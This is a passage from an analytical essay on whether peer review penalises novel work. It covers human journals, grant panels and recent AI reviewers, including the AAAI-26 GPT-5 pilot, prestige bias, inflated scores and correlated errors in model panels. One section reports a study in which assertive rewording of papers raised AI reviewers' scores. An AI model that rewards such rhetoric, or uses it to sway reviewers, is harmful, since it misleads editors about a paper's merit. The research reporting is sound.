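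Chance makes it even harder to tell. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment that Peters and Ceci published in 1982. They resubmitted twelve psychology papers to the journals that had already printed them, after replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented ones of low status. Only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". Bias against low-status affiliations may explain some of these rejections, but the journals rejected about 80% of all submissions. At that rate, they would have rejected about seven of the nine whatever the affiliation. The experiment also had no comparison group of papers that kept their original affiliations.

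NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, measured the randomness of its review process in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that the second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the first had accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. Lawrence Morley's two rejections for the idea of magnetic stripes on the sea floor are therefore weak evidence of prejudice on their own, since detecting prejudice requires looking at many decisions.

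### Grant panels and very new ideas

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. These reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

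To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. The team then calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so 11 new pairs would give it a share of one in six.

Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight line fits this pattern badly, but it puts the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel one. That estimate uses 689 scores of proposals from inside the school, for which the team could account for applicants' publication records. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier version of the work, reports a penalty that sounds milder, with one standard deviation more novelty lowering a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points.

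Self-interest does not seem to explain the penalty for novelty. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest away, but they were no harsher on novelty. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts misread ideas outside their experience. However, the experiment randomized the evaluators but could not randomize novelty, and the team concedes that the most novel ideas may have had poorer prospects. If so, the low scores reflected a fair expectation of those prospects, not suppression.

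In a much larger study, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined grant renewals. They analysed 103,164 funding periods of R01 grants, the standard research grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways from the work each grant had produced, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth. Renewal rates were 11.1 percentage points lower for the most disruptive grants, whose papers tended to displace earlier work, and 9.5 points lower for grants with extreme outcomes. They were 6.9 points lower when investigators had moved away from their previous research, and 4.0 points lower when their research had differed from that of others in their field.

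Some of this penalty is reasonable, because extreme outcomes include complete failures, which a panel has good reason not to renew. But among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often. That would happen if panels held risky projects to a higher standard, although risky research might also attract more patent citations for other reasons. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that the penalty for risk was larger for new investigators. Novelty alone was associated with higher renewal rates, which seems to contradict the medical-school experiment.

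Funders could take disagreement among reviewers as a sign of promise, but this might not help novel ideas much. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments*, found that scientists prefer to fund projects on which reviewers disagree, and estimated that following this preference would change one in ten marginal NIH funding decisions. At the medical school, however, reviewers disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about the rest, and gave the most novel ones lower scores.

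### What journals turn away

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*, which accepted 62 of them. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports that 757 of the 946 rejected papers later appeared elsewhere. The editors and reviewers generally judged well, since papers with better reviews later earned more citations. But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, including 12 that editors turned down without sending them to reviewers (desk rejection).

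The journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, but this does not show that they were biased against outstanding work. They accepted about 7.6% of the papers that were eventually published, and if they had drawn that share by lot, they would still have missed all 14 about one time in three. The result also shows no sign of skill at recognising outstanding work, although 14 papers are too few to settle that. The 14 were not necessarily unconventional either. A paper describing a widely used method can collect enormous numbers of citations without contradicting anyone, and a clinical journal may decline an excellent laboratory study because its readers treat patients.

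Broader evidence supports the journals' judgement of ordinary papers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares rejected manuscripts with the median paper in the journal that eventually published them, which removes much of the advantage of appearing in a famous journal. The rejected manuscripts received about 40% as many citations as the median paper.

Citations take time to accumulate, however, and seem to take longer for novel papers. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied research articles from 2001 in every field. They called a paper novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely pairings. Citation counts varied more among novel papers than among other papers. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to become top-cited in the long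 run, but other fields recognised them while their own did not.

The researchers' summary on Social Science Space adds that moderately novel papers were more likely to become top-cited only when citations were counted for at least nine years. Standard measures usually count them for two or three. An AI system that ranks papers by citations would therefore rank much of this work too low for most of a decade, even if it had no rule against novelty.

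Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. A journal's impact factor measures how often other papers cite its recent articles. Leading journals may have rejected the novel papers or never received them. Data on published papers alone cannot show which happened.

### Forty-nine journals that did not penalise novelty

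Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, avoided part of that problem by obtaining publishers' records of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Their main analysis covers 20,538 manuscripts sent to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 sent to 47 physics journals. They too looked at pairs of journals in the reference list, but scored how unusual each pair was:

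z = (times other papers cited the pair together − times expected by chance) / standard deviation of the chance figure

A pair of journals scores −3 if papers cited the two together 50 times, when random shuffling of references gave an average of 80 with a standard deviation of 10. A manuscript's novelty depends on its more unusual pairs (the 10th percentile of its scores), and its conventionality depends on its typical pair (the median score). A manuscript can therefore be high in both.

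The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Referees as a whole neither favoured nor penalised novelty, and they disagreed no more about novel papers than about others. The preference came mostly from editors. Among papers that referees liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often than the least novel, and at *Cell* the gap was 18 points. An AI reviewer trained only on referees' reports would have little chance to learn this preference.

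This is the best evidence against a general prejudice against novelty. But in the same data, the most conventional fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points above the least conventional fifth, a gap more than three times as large as the one for novelty. *Cell* was an exception, but across the pooled journals, the manuscripts most likely to be accepted made a few surprising connections within a familiar literature. Papers that drew on an unusually wide range of journals did worse, which may help explain why Wang and colleagues found that papers with entirely new combinations tended to appear in less prominent journals.

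Many rejected papers are missing from the analysis because Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published versions. At *Cell*, they could not find a published version of 46% of the rejected submissions. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary papers and accepts 20 of each. If researchers can later find 70% of the rejected ordinary papers but only 50% of the rejected novel ones, the acceptance rate will appear to be 26% for ordinary papers and 33% for novel ones, even though the journal accepted both at the same rate. Teplitskiy and colleagues consider severe bias unlikely, partly because novelty at submission also predicted acceptance in a subset of 2,778 *Cell* manuscripts. But every paper in that subset had been published somewhere, so the check cannot rule out this problem.

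### Why the results differ

The difference between grant proposals and finished papers explains part of the conflict. For this distinction, Teplitskiy and colleagues draw on a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which reviewers value results that change people's minds. A claim can change minds only if people doubted it beforehand. A grant applicant can offer only the doubted claim, while someone submitting a finished paper can also show the evidence.

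In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one successful experiment raised the probability of an unlikely claim from 2% to 67%, a gain of 65 points. The same evidence would raise a claim already thought 60% likely to 99%, a gain of only 39 points. An editor looking for papers that change minds could therefore prefer the unlikely claim, and a panel that wants its projects to succeed could prefer the safer one, without either being prejudiced. Grant renewals fall between these two cases because applicants already have some results to show, which may be why novel work did well there even though risky work did not.

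The studies also measure novelty in different ways. New keyword pairs, new journal pairs and merely unusual journal pairs pick out different papers, and none of these measures shows whether a paper contradicts what specialists believe. Of the studies described here, only Mahoney's gave reviewers a result that directly contradicted their own theory, and it found the clearest penalty. A paper can combine distant fields without contradicting specialists in any of them. Results from journals that welcome such papers are therefore weak evidence of how the same journals would treat a paper that challenged specialists as Wegener's theory of continental drift did.

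Other work never reaches a reviewer. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private funding programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that applicants abandon a third to a half of the projects that funders turn down. If scientists expect reviewers to dislike bold ideas and submit only their strongest bold papers, reviewers could hold those papers to a higher standard and still accept them at the same rate as cautious ones.

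Novel work may be held back before it reaches a reviewer. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to areas of the life sciences after a leading researcher died early. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, treat the study as confirmation of the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win when their opponents die. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that person was alive. If so, even a perfectly fair journal would have received few of their papers.

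### Novel, disruptive and correct

A paper can combine ideas in a new way without displacing any of them. The disruption index measures displacement from later citations:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite its references but not the work. If 60 later papers cite only the work, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. A value near 1 means later papers cite the work instead of its references, and a value near −1 means they cite the work alongside its references.

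Across 41 million papers published from 1965 to 2024, Li and colleagues found that disruption was negatively correlated with novelty, measured by unusual pairs of journals in a paper's references. Their example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundation for the modern computer. Its seven references were the standard works of mathematical logic, so this measure would rate it as conventional. They also found that novel papers attract attention quickly and disruptive ones have lasting influence. The quick attention to novel papers is hard to reconcile with their slow recognition in Wang and colleagues' data, which is another reason not to treat "novelty" as a single quantity.

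Reviewers do not seem to reward or punish disruption consistently either. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares 8,586 papers accepted at ICLR, another large AI conference, with 13,716 that it rejected. Average review scores had essentially no correlation with how disruptive the papers later became, as measured by a citation-based metric called EDM. The most disruptive tenth included 10.3% of the rejected papers and 9.5% of the accepted ones. These figures could mean that reviewers have no bias against disruptive work or that they cannot recognise it.

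None of these measures shows whether a paper was right. Eddy Palmer's finding that stomachs contained no spiral bacteria was conventional and wrong, and a paper that led a whole field to pursue a false result could score high on disruption until someone found the error. Low scores for novel proposals may therefore reflect suppression or good judgement, and high citation counts can't show which. Researchers might be able to tell from referees' old reports on claims that later evidence has settled, but journals rarely release their files on rejected papers.

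## AI reviewers at a large conference, and how they score disruptive papers

AI conferences publish many of their reviews, including some for papers they reject, and several have run experiments on their own review process. The largest trial of AI review so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote one review for each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked and what participants thought of it.

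### How the AAAI-26 system reviewed a paper

The system first converted each PDF into a text version, because in early tests the model had misread equations and tables. GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages, each with its own prompt and with the results of the earlier stages available:

1. **Story:** whether the paper fills a real gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports its main claim.
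2. **Presentation:** whether a researcher could follow it easily.
3. **Evaluations:** whether the comparisons, data and statistics were adequate. The model could run code to check.
4. **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables were right, again with code.
5. **Significance:** how new and competitive the work was. Here the model could search the web for related papers.

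GPT-5 combined its findings into a draft review, reread the draft against the paper, flagged unsupported claims, factual mistakes and unclear citations, and then wrote a final version. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language, and people inspected the ones it flagged. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. In the first phase, each paper also had at least two human reviews, and senior committee members could read all the reviews before deciding which papers went on to a second phase. Authors could reply to reviews only in that second phase, so an author whose paper was rejected in the first had no chance to correct a mistaken AI review. This probably hurts unusual papers most, because reviewers are more likely to misread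 them.

In the significance stage, the organisers told the model to look for published work at leading venues and to disregard preprints, papers posted online before peer review. This rule helps by keeping out fringe papers, and it may also have discouraged invented references. When the organisers checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews, they found only one error, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

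The AAAI-26 rule could harm an unconventional paper. Early support for an unpopular claim often appears in preprints or minor journals, so the model would compare the paper only with work that earlier reviewers had accepted. If they had wrongly rejected related work, their rejection would also count against the new paper. In 1961, for example, a reviewer following the rule would have ignored Harry Hess's still unpublished paper on seafloor spreading when judging another paper on the same idea.

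But the rule can also help an author, because a similar idea in someone else's preprint no longer counts against the paper's originality. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The organisers could find out by running the significance stage twice on the same papers, with and without preprints.

### What authors and reviewers thought

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses, each about one review, and 2,009 of them were about AI reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54).

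Human reviews did better on the other three measures. Respondents found the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Taking part was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from the AI, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected the ratings.

In written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. One author, who otherwise praised the system, thought it could miss "the novelty of work that deviates slightly from mainstream approaches". The organisers' test gives this complaint some support. They had a model plant 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference and counted how many the system reported. It caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those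 in significance, the lowest rate of the five types. The significance stage alone had caught 53%, so the system dropped some of these findings when it wrote the final review. The test counted only planted errors that the system found, so a reviewer that objected to everything would also have scored well.

AI reviewers that overemphasise minor issues could put unconventional papers at a disadvantage. Authors who expect disbelief often add extra checks, which give a reviewer more to criticise. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that the latest AI reviewers tend to draw their criticisms from the appendix, where authors usually put such checks. An editor who counts objections might then prefer a paper with less supporting evidence.

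Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said that an AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The effect of the AI reviews on decisions is unknown, because people may not notice what influences them, and every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group.

### A randomised experiment at ICML 2026

Another leading AI conference, ICML, did use a comparison group in 2026, but to study a different use of AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested two rules for human reviewers. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work or draft the review.

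For 16,877 papers, the authors had agreed to either rule, the one banning AI in reviewing or the one allowing it. The organisers randomly moved a tenth of these papers to reviewers under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce. On a scale from 1 to 6, the moved papers scored 3.31 on average and the rest scored 3.32. Reviews were about 7% longer when the rules allowed AI.

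Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes the result harder to interpret. In a separate comparison, the organisers randomly assigned individual reviewers to either the ban or the permissive rule. Detection software classed 48% of a sample of reviews as human-written under the ban, and 35% under the permissive rule. If these figures are right, the ban changed how people wrote only about 13 reviews in 100. The average difference in scores on the same papers was almost zero, with a margin of error of about 0.07 points. If the ban changed scores by half a point in those 13 reviews out of 100, the average would change by only about 0.07 points, so the experiment could have missed the effect.

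Reviewers' own reports suggest a much larger difference in use. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive rule. If those figures are accurate, any effect the experiment missed would be at most about a tenth of a point. Either way, these are averages over all papers, so the effects could cancel out if AI use raised scores for conventional papers and lowered them for unconventional ones.

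### Do AI reviewers mark down disruptive papers?

In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) looked for this kind of difference. They collected 28,033 papers, nearly all submitted to AI conferences between 2017 and 2023, with their human review scores. They asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to rate papers from 1 to 10. For a subset with later citation records, they calculated how the human and model scores correlated with the papers' outcomes.

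| Later measure of the paper | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption index | −0.09 | −0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, the strongest of the nine |
| Novelty | −0.10 | about 0.04 to 0.10 for most models |
| Conventionality | −0.13 | about 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b |

Both human and AI reviewers gave slightly lower scores to papers that later proved disruptive, and the tendency was strongest in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. Akella and colleagues warn that AI reviewers could further marginalize disruptive ideas, but the model's correlation of −0.21 between score and disruptiveness is weak. If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped curves, the model would rate the more disruptive of two randomly chosen papers higher about 43 times in 100, compared with about 47 for human reviewers.

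The correlation may also rest on few papers. In another test on the same subset, the researchers matched only 339 papers for gpt-oss-120b. With 339 papers, a correlation of −0.21 has a margin of error of about ±0.10. The human figure lies just outside that range and also has a margin of error.

The disruption index itself could produce such a result, because it falls when a paper cites popular earlier work, whatever the paper claims. The paper in the earlier example had an index of 0.4. If it had also cited a standard method that 200 other papers later cited, its index would have been 0.13, although its argument and influence would be the same. A reviewer that rewards thorough reference lists would therefore seem to penalize disruptive papers.

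The novelty result is even harder to interpret. Akella and colleagues take it to mean that humans scored novel papers slightly lower and models did not. But they seem to have used the measure based on unusual pairs of journals, where a lower z-score means a more novel paper. If they did not reverse that scale, the positive correlations mean models favoured less novel papers and human reviewers favoured more novel ones. Novelty and conventionality show the same pattern in the table, as they would if both were raw z-scores.

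The models may also have recognised some of the papers, because all nine were released after the papers and their training text could have included later discussion of the famous ones. This could explain why gpt-oss-120b's scores tracked citations better than the human scores did. The nine models are well behind the best systems of late 2026 and, unlike the AAAI-26 system, they had no access to search or code.

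Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, describe two smaller studies that also leave the question unsettled. Huang and colleagues gave six models 965 biomedical papers, some of which the disruption index classed as disruptive. The models could partly tell more original papers from less original ones, but they were too lenient. Machado had ChatGPT-4o choose between pairs of proposals from a set of 139 submitted to the Austrian Science Fund. Proposals that human reviewers rated as more novel were more likely to win human approval, but the model was no more likely to choose them. A model that doesn't favor novelty where humans do could put unconventional applicants at a disadvantage even without penalizing them.

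### Inflated scores and weak agreement

The clearest fault in Akella and colleagues' models was that they scored papers too high. Given the full papers, the models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0, while human scores mostly fell between 3 and 7. The models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans had rated 3 or lower, but by about one point or less on those rated 7 or higher. If the human scores were right, the models would wrongly accept far more papers than they would wrongly reject. Telling gpt-oss-120b to reserve high scores for exceptional work and allowing it more reasoning cut its average error from 1.9 points to 1.1.

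*The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced an early automated research system, found a similar imbalance in its AI reviewer. The reviewer rejected fewer of the papers that ICLR had accepted than human reviewers did, and accepted more of those that ICLR had rejected. Both comparisons assume the conference's decisions were correct, so rightly accepting an unconventional paper that the conference had rejected would count as an error.

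Fully AI-written reviews separate good papers from bad ones poorly, according to an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs by Sharma and colleagues, which *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises. Generous scores could be harmless if the papers stayed in the right order, but when most papers score about 8, a small change in score due to wording or an author's reputation can decide which ones a conference accepts.

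The models' scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.15, but human reviewers' scores also correlate weakly with each other. *The AI Scientist* reports that, across 500 ICLR papers, the correlation was 0.14 between two human reviewers of the same paper and 0.18 between its AI reviewer and the human average.

The AI's correlation of 0.18 with the average human score does not show that it agreed with humans better than they agree with each other. An average of several reviewers' scores contains less random error than one reviewer's score, so other scores tend to correlate with it more strongly. If two human reviewers correlate at 0.14, one of them should correlate with the average of three others at about 0.21, which is higher than the AI's 0.18. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found the same thing in grant reviewing. The best model seemed to outdo human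 reviewers when compared with average scores, but individual reviewers agreed with each other more than the model agreed with any of them.

### Text that surprises a model

A language model can also register how unusual a paper is without judging it. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, used perplexity, a per-word version of the surprisingness measure that researchers applied to historical models:

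perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word, given the words before it)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Zhang and Evans calculated perplexity for the abstracts of more than two million papers published just after five open models were trained, so the models could not have memorised them. Perplexity depends partly on wording, but replacing words with synonyms changed it by less than half a standard deviation.

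Human reviewers of 8,005 conference papers did not penalise surprising papers (those with higher perplexity). Average ratings rose very slightly with perplexity, extremely high ratings became more common, and award-winning papers had higher perplexity than the rest. Reviewers of surprising papers also used more words such as "perhaps" and "might". On two of the four models tested, those papers had a wider gap between their highest and lowest ratings. In the humanities, however, the least surprising work received the most citations and praise.

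These results concern human verdicts, and a model asked for a verdict might not rate text it assigns a low probability as favorably as human reviewers do. The results do suggest that a conference could calculate each submission's perplexity and send the most surprising ones to an extra human reviewer. Zhang and Evans found surprising papers among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work, so some of these submissions would be excellent and many would not, and the extra reviewer would still have to decide which were right.

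### Claiming to be new

When AI reviewers reward novelty, they may be responding to an author's claim of novelty. Kousha and Thelwall examined ChatGPT's scores for about 99,000 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. The scores ranged from 1 to 4 and were based only on titles and abstracts. Articles whose abstracts contained any of 282 phrases such as "for the first time" or "a novel approach" scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher, depending on the broad field. The gap was usually largest for originality.

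Articles that claim to be new often are new, so this does not show that the phrases caused the higher scores. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tested the effect of wording more directly by using language models to rewrite 120 ICLR submissions to sound more assertive or more cautious, while trying to leave the science unchanged. Five AI reviewers then scored the versions. The share of papers that reached at least a "weak accept" differed by 12 percentage points between assertive and cautious claims of novelty, and by 13 points between strong and weak presentations of the evidence. Most of the novelty effect came from reviewers penalizing caution.

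This bias can cause both kinds of error, because a careful author with a correct but surprising result has good reason to write cautiously and loses marks for it, while an author who is sure of a wrong theory gains them. American geologists in the 1920s preferred cautious writing, so an AI reviewer with this bias might have judged Wegener's theory more favorably than they did, but also Hörbiger's mistaken theory of cosmic ice.

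### Who wrote the paper

Where reviewers can see authors' names, prestige bias affects outsiders more directly. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth et al., 2025) tested nine models on 252 ICLR submissions, changing one fact about the author at a time. Most comparisons were ties, but when the ratings differed, all nine models favoured highly ranked universities. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, for instance, rated accepted papers higher in 25% of comparisons when the author was listed at a highly ranked university, and lower in 7%.

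Some of these differences changed decisions to accept or reject. With a highly ranked university attached, the model QwQ-32B would have accepted 21.4% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected 3.2% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. With a low-ranked university, the figures were 17.5% and 7.9%. Depending on the model, papers also scored higher in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons when the author had 100 publications at top venues instead of none, and they rarely scored lower.

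*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a different setting. The researchers showed GPT-4o-mini ten papers from the journal *PNAS* under invented names, with affiliations to Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. As editor, the model scored papers about 1% lower when they came from the less prestigious universities. As reviewer, it recommended rejecting 7.2% of those papers, compared with 6.7% of papers from Harvard and Stanford, a difference that was only just statistically significant. These were published papers of high quality, and the researchers expect prestige to matter more for borderline ones.

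A reviewer cannot check whether authors really ran the experiments they describe, and their institution's record might have some bearing on that. Howell and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call the effect bias on the grounds that the text was identical and the affiliation added no information about the work. But the models also applied the penalty to claims they did not have to take on trust, and a proof or a public dataset is no weaker for coming from a small university.

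Even a model neutral about ideas could suppress unconventional claims in this way, if outsiders make more such claims. The earlier study of researchers who died young suggests they may, since the outsiders who moved into those researchers' fields drew on different literature. Barry Marshall, as a young doctor in Perth, would probably have scored lower for both his affiliation and his publication record.

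Hiding names is the obvious remedy, and AAAI-26 did so, but it may not be enough when the reviewer is a language model. Even after Howell and colleagues removed the names, GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers, because preprints or press coverage were in its training text. The researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts to prevent this. A reviewer that can search the web might find a paper's own preprint, so the AAAI-26 rule against preprints may also have helped protect anonymity.

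### Better reviews, and whether they are fairer

These faults come mostly from older or smaller models, and the best AI reviews have improved a great deal. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with unusually good human reviewers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on papers before submission. In a survey, 88% of 74 authors rated the review they received as high or very high in quality.

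The experiment covered 134 human reviews of 124 drafts, which ranged from statistical studies to purely qualitative ones. Claude reviewed each draft twice, once under the same instructions as the humans and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 judged the reviews with their authorship hidden, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

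An AI judge might prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Other recent comparisons have been less one-sided. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had scientists judge every point in a set of reviews, and GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. The result for Claude Opus 4.8 is still the strongest evidence that AI can now write better reviews than experts.

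More accurate reviews should help papers that are correct but unconventional in one respect. Such papers often draw objections based on a misreading, and a reviewer who makes a third as many false statements gives an editor fewer bad reasons to reject them. But King and Worthington did not test how either kind of reviewer treated unconventional work. The human reviewers were also told not to focus on whether a paper met a particular journal's standard, so the experiment provides little evidence about acceptance and rejection.

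A reviewer can also be unfair without making any false statement. If two papers each contain ten real flaws, and a reviewer finds eight in the surprising one and four in the familiar one, every criticism is correct, but an editor will think the surprising paper is twice as bad. Mahoney's referees behaved like this. Those who disliked the results were far more likely to notice the mistake in the manuscript, so they would have scored higher on a measure of accuracy.

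Mahoney's experiment would be easy to repeat with an AI reviewer. A researcher could plant the same flaws in two versions of a paper, one whose results support the prevailing view and one whose results contradict it, and count how many flaws the reviewer reports in each. Mahoney needed separate groups of referees because anyone who read both versions would notice that the results had been changed. A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so the same model could review both.

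## Panels of AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

An author whose paper one journal rejects can send it to another. In the earlier study of three leading medical journals, most of the rejected papers later appeared elsewhere. This second chance depends on the next journal judging the paper independently. If every journal relied on the same AI reviewer, it would repeat its mistakes about a paper at each one. This would happen even with an excellent reviewer, and King and Worthington found that a single AI review can now be better than those of strong human experts.

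Suppose a paper is correct but unconventional, and each of five journals has an 80% chance of rejecting it. If the journals judge independently, the probability that all five reject it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If all five use the same AI reviewer, and it gives the same verdict each time, the probability is 80%. Even if the shared reviewer wrongly rejected only half of such papers, it would shut out more of them (50%) than the five independent journals would (33%).

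Independent journals also publish more wrong papers. If each of five journals accepts 5% of wrong papers, an author who tries all five has about a 23% chance of getting a wrong paper published, compared with 5% if the journals share a reviewer. In the earlier example of a thousand unconventional claims, 20 of them correct, independent journals would publish about 9 more correct papers and about 173 more wrong ones than journals that share a reviewer, assuming every author keeps trying until a paper is accepted or all five journals have rejected it.

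Some of that difference comes from leniency, which a shared reviewer could match by lowering its standard. If its scores for correct and wrong papers follow bell curves of equal width, a shared reviewer that passes 23% of wrong papers, as the five independent journals together do, would pass about 52% of correct ones. The journals pass 67%, and the extra 15 percentage points come from having five separate readings of the paper.

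Human journals are not fully independent either. Most American geologists disliked continental drift for similar reasons, so a supporter of the theory would have gained little by trying a fifth American journal. The true figure for human journals is therefore between 33% and 80%, and AI reviewers might push it towards 80%.

### How many opinions a panel really holds

A panel combines several opinions of the same paper, usually by averaging scores or taking a vote. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it cannot cancel errors that the judges share. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's:

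effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges, all assumed to be equally accurate, and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. The panel counts as n judges if r is 0 and as one judge if r is 1. Eight judges with r = 0.3 count as 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 when r = 0.3. A hundred judges would already be close to that limit.

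In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula, which the paper credits to the statistician Leslie Kish, to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case.

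The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Differences in difficulty between pairs explained only about 7% of the shortfall in the main analysis. Human annotators were not independent either. Across three sets of questions, the effective number of independent judges was between 4.0 and 5.8 for the humans, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

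When AI reviewers make the same mistakes, a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a rejection is twice as likely for a wrong paper as for a correct one. Nine independent rejections would divide the odds that the paper is correct by 512, but nine copies of one opinion should divide them by only 2. An editor who treats the reviews as independent when they are nearly copies will be too confident that the paper is wrong.

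A panel of models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the analysis controlled for company and design, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

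*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests the errors may correlate because developers train on much the same internet text, adjust their models to similar human ratings, and build them on the same basic architecture. The correlations are probably higher than the models' shared faults alone would produce, because every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

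### Algorithmic monoculture

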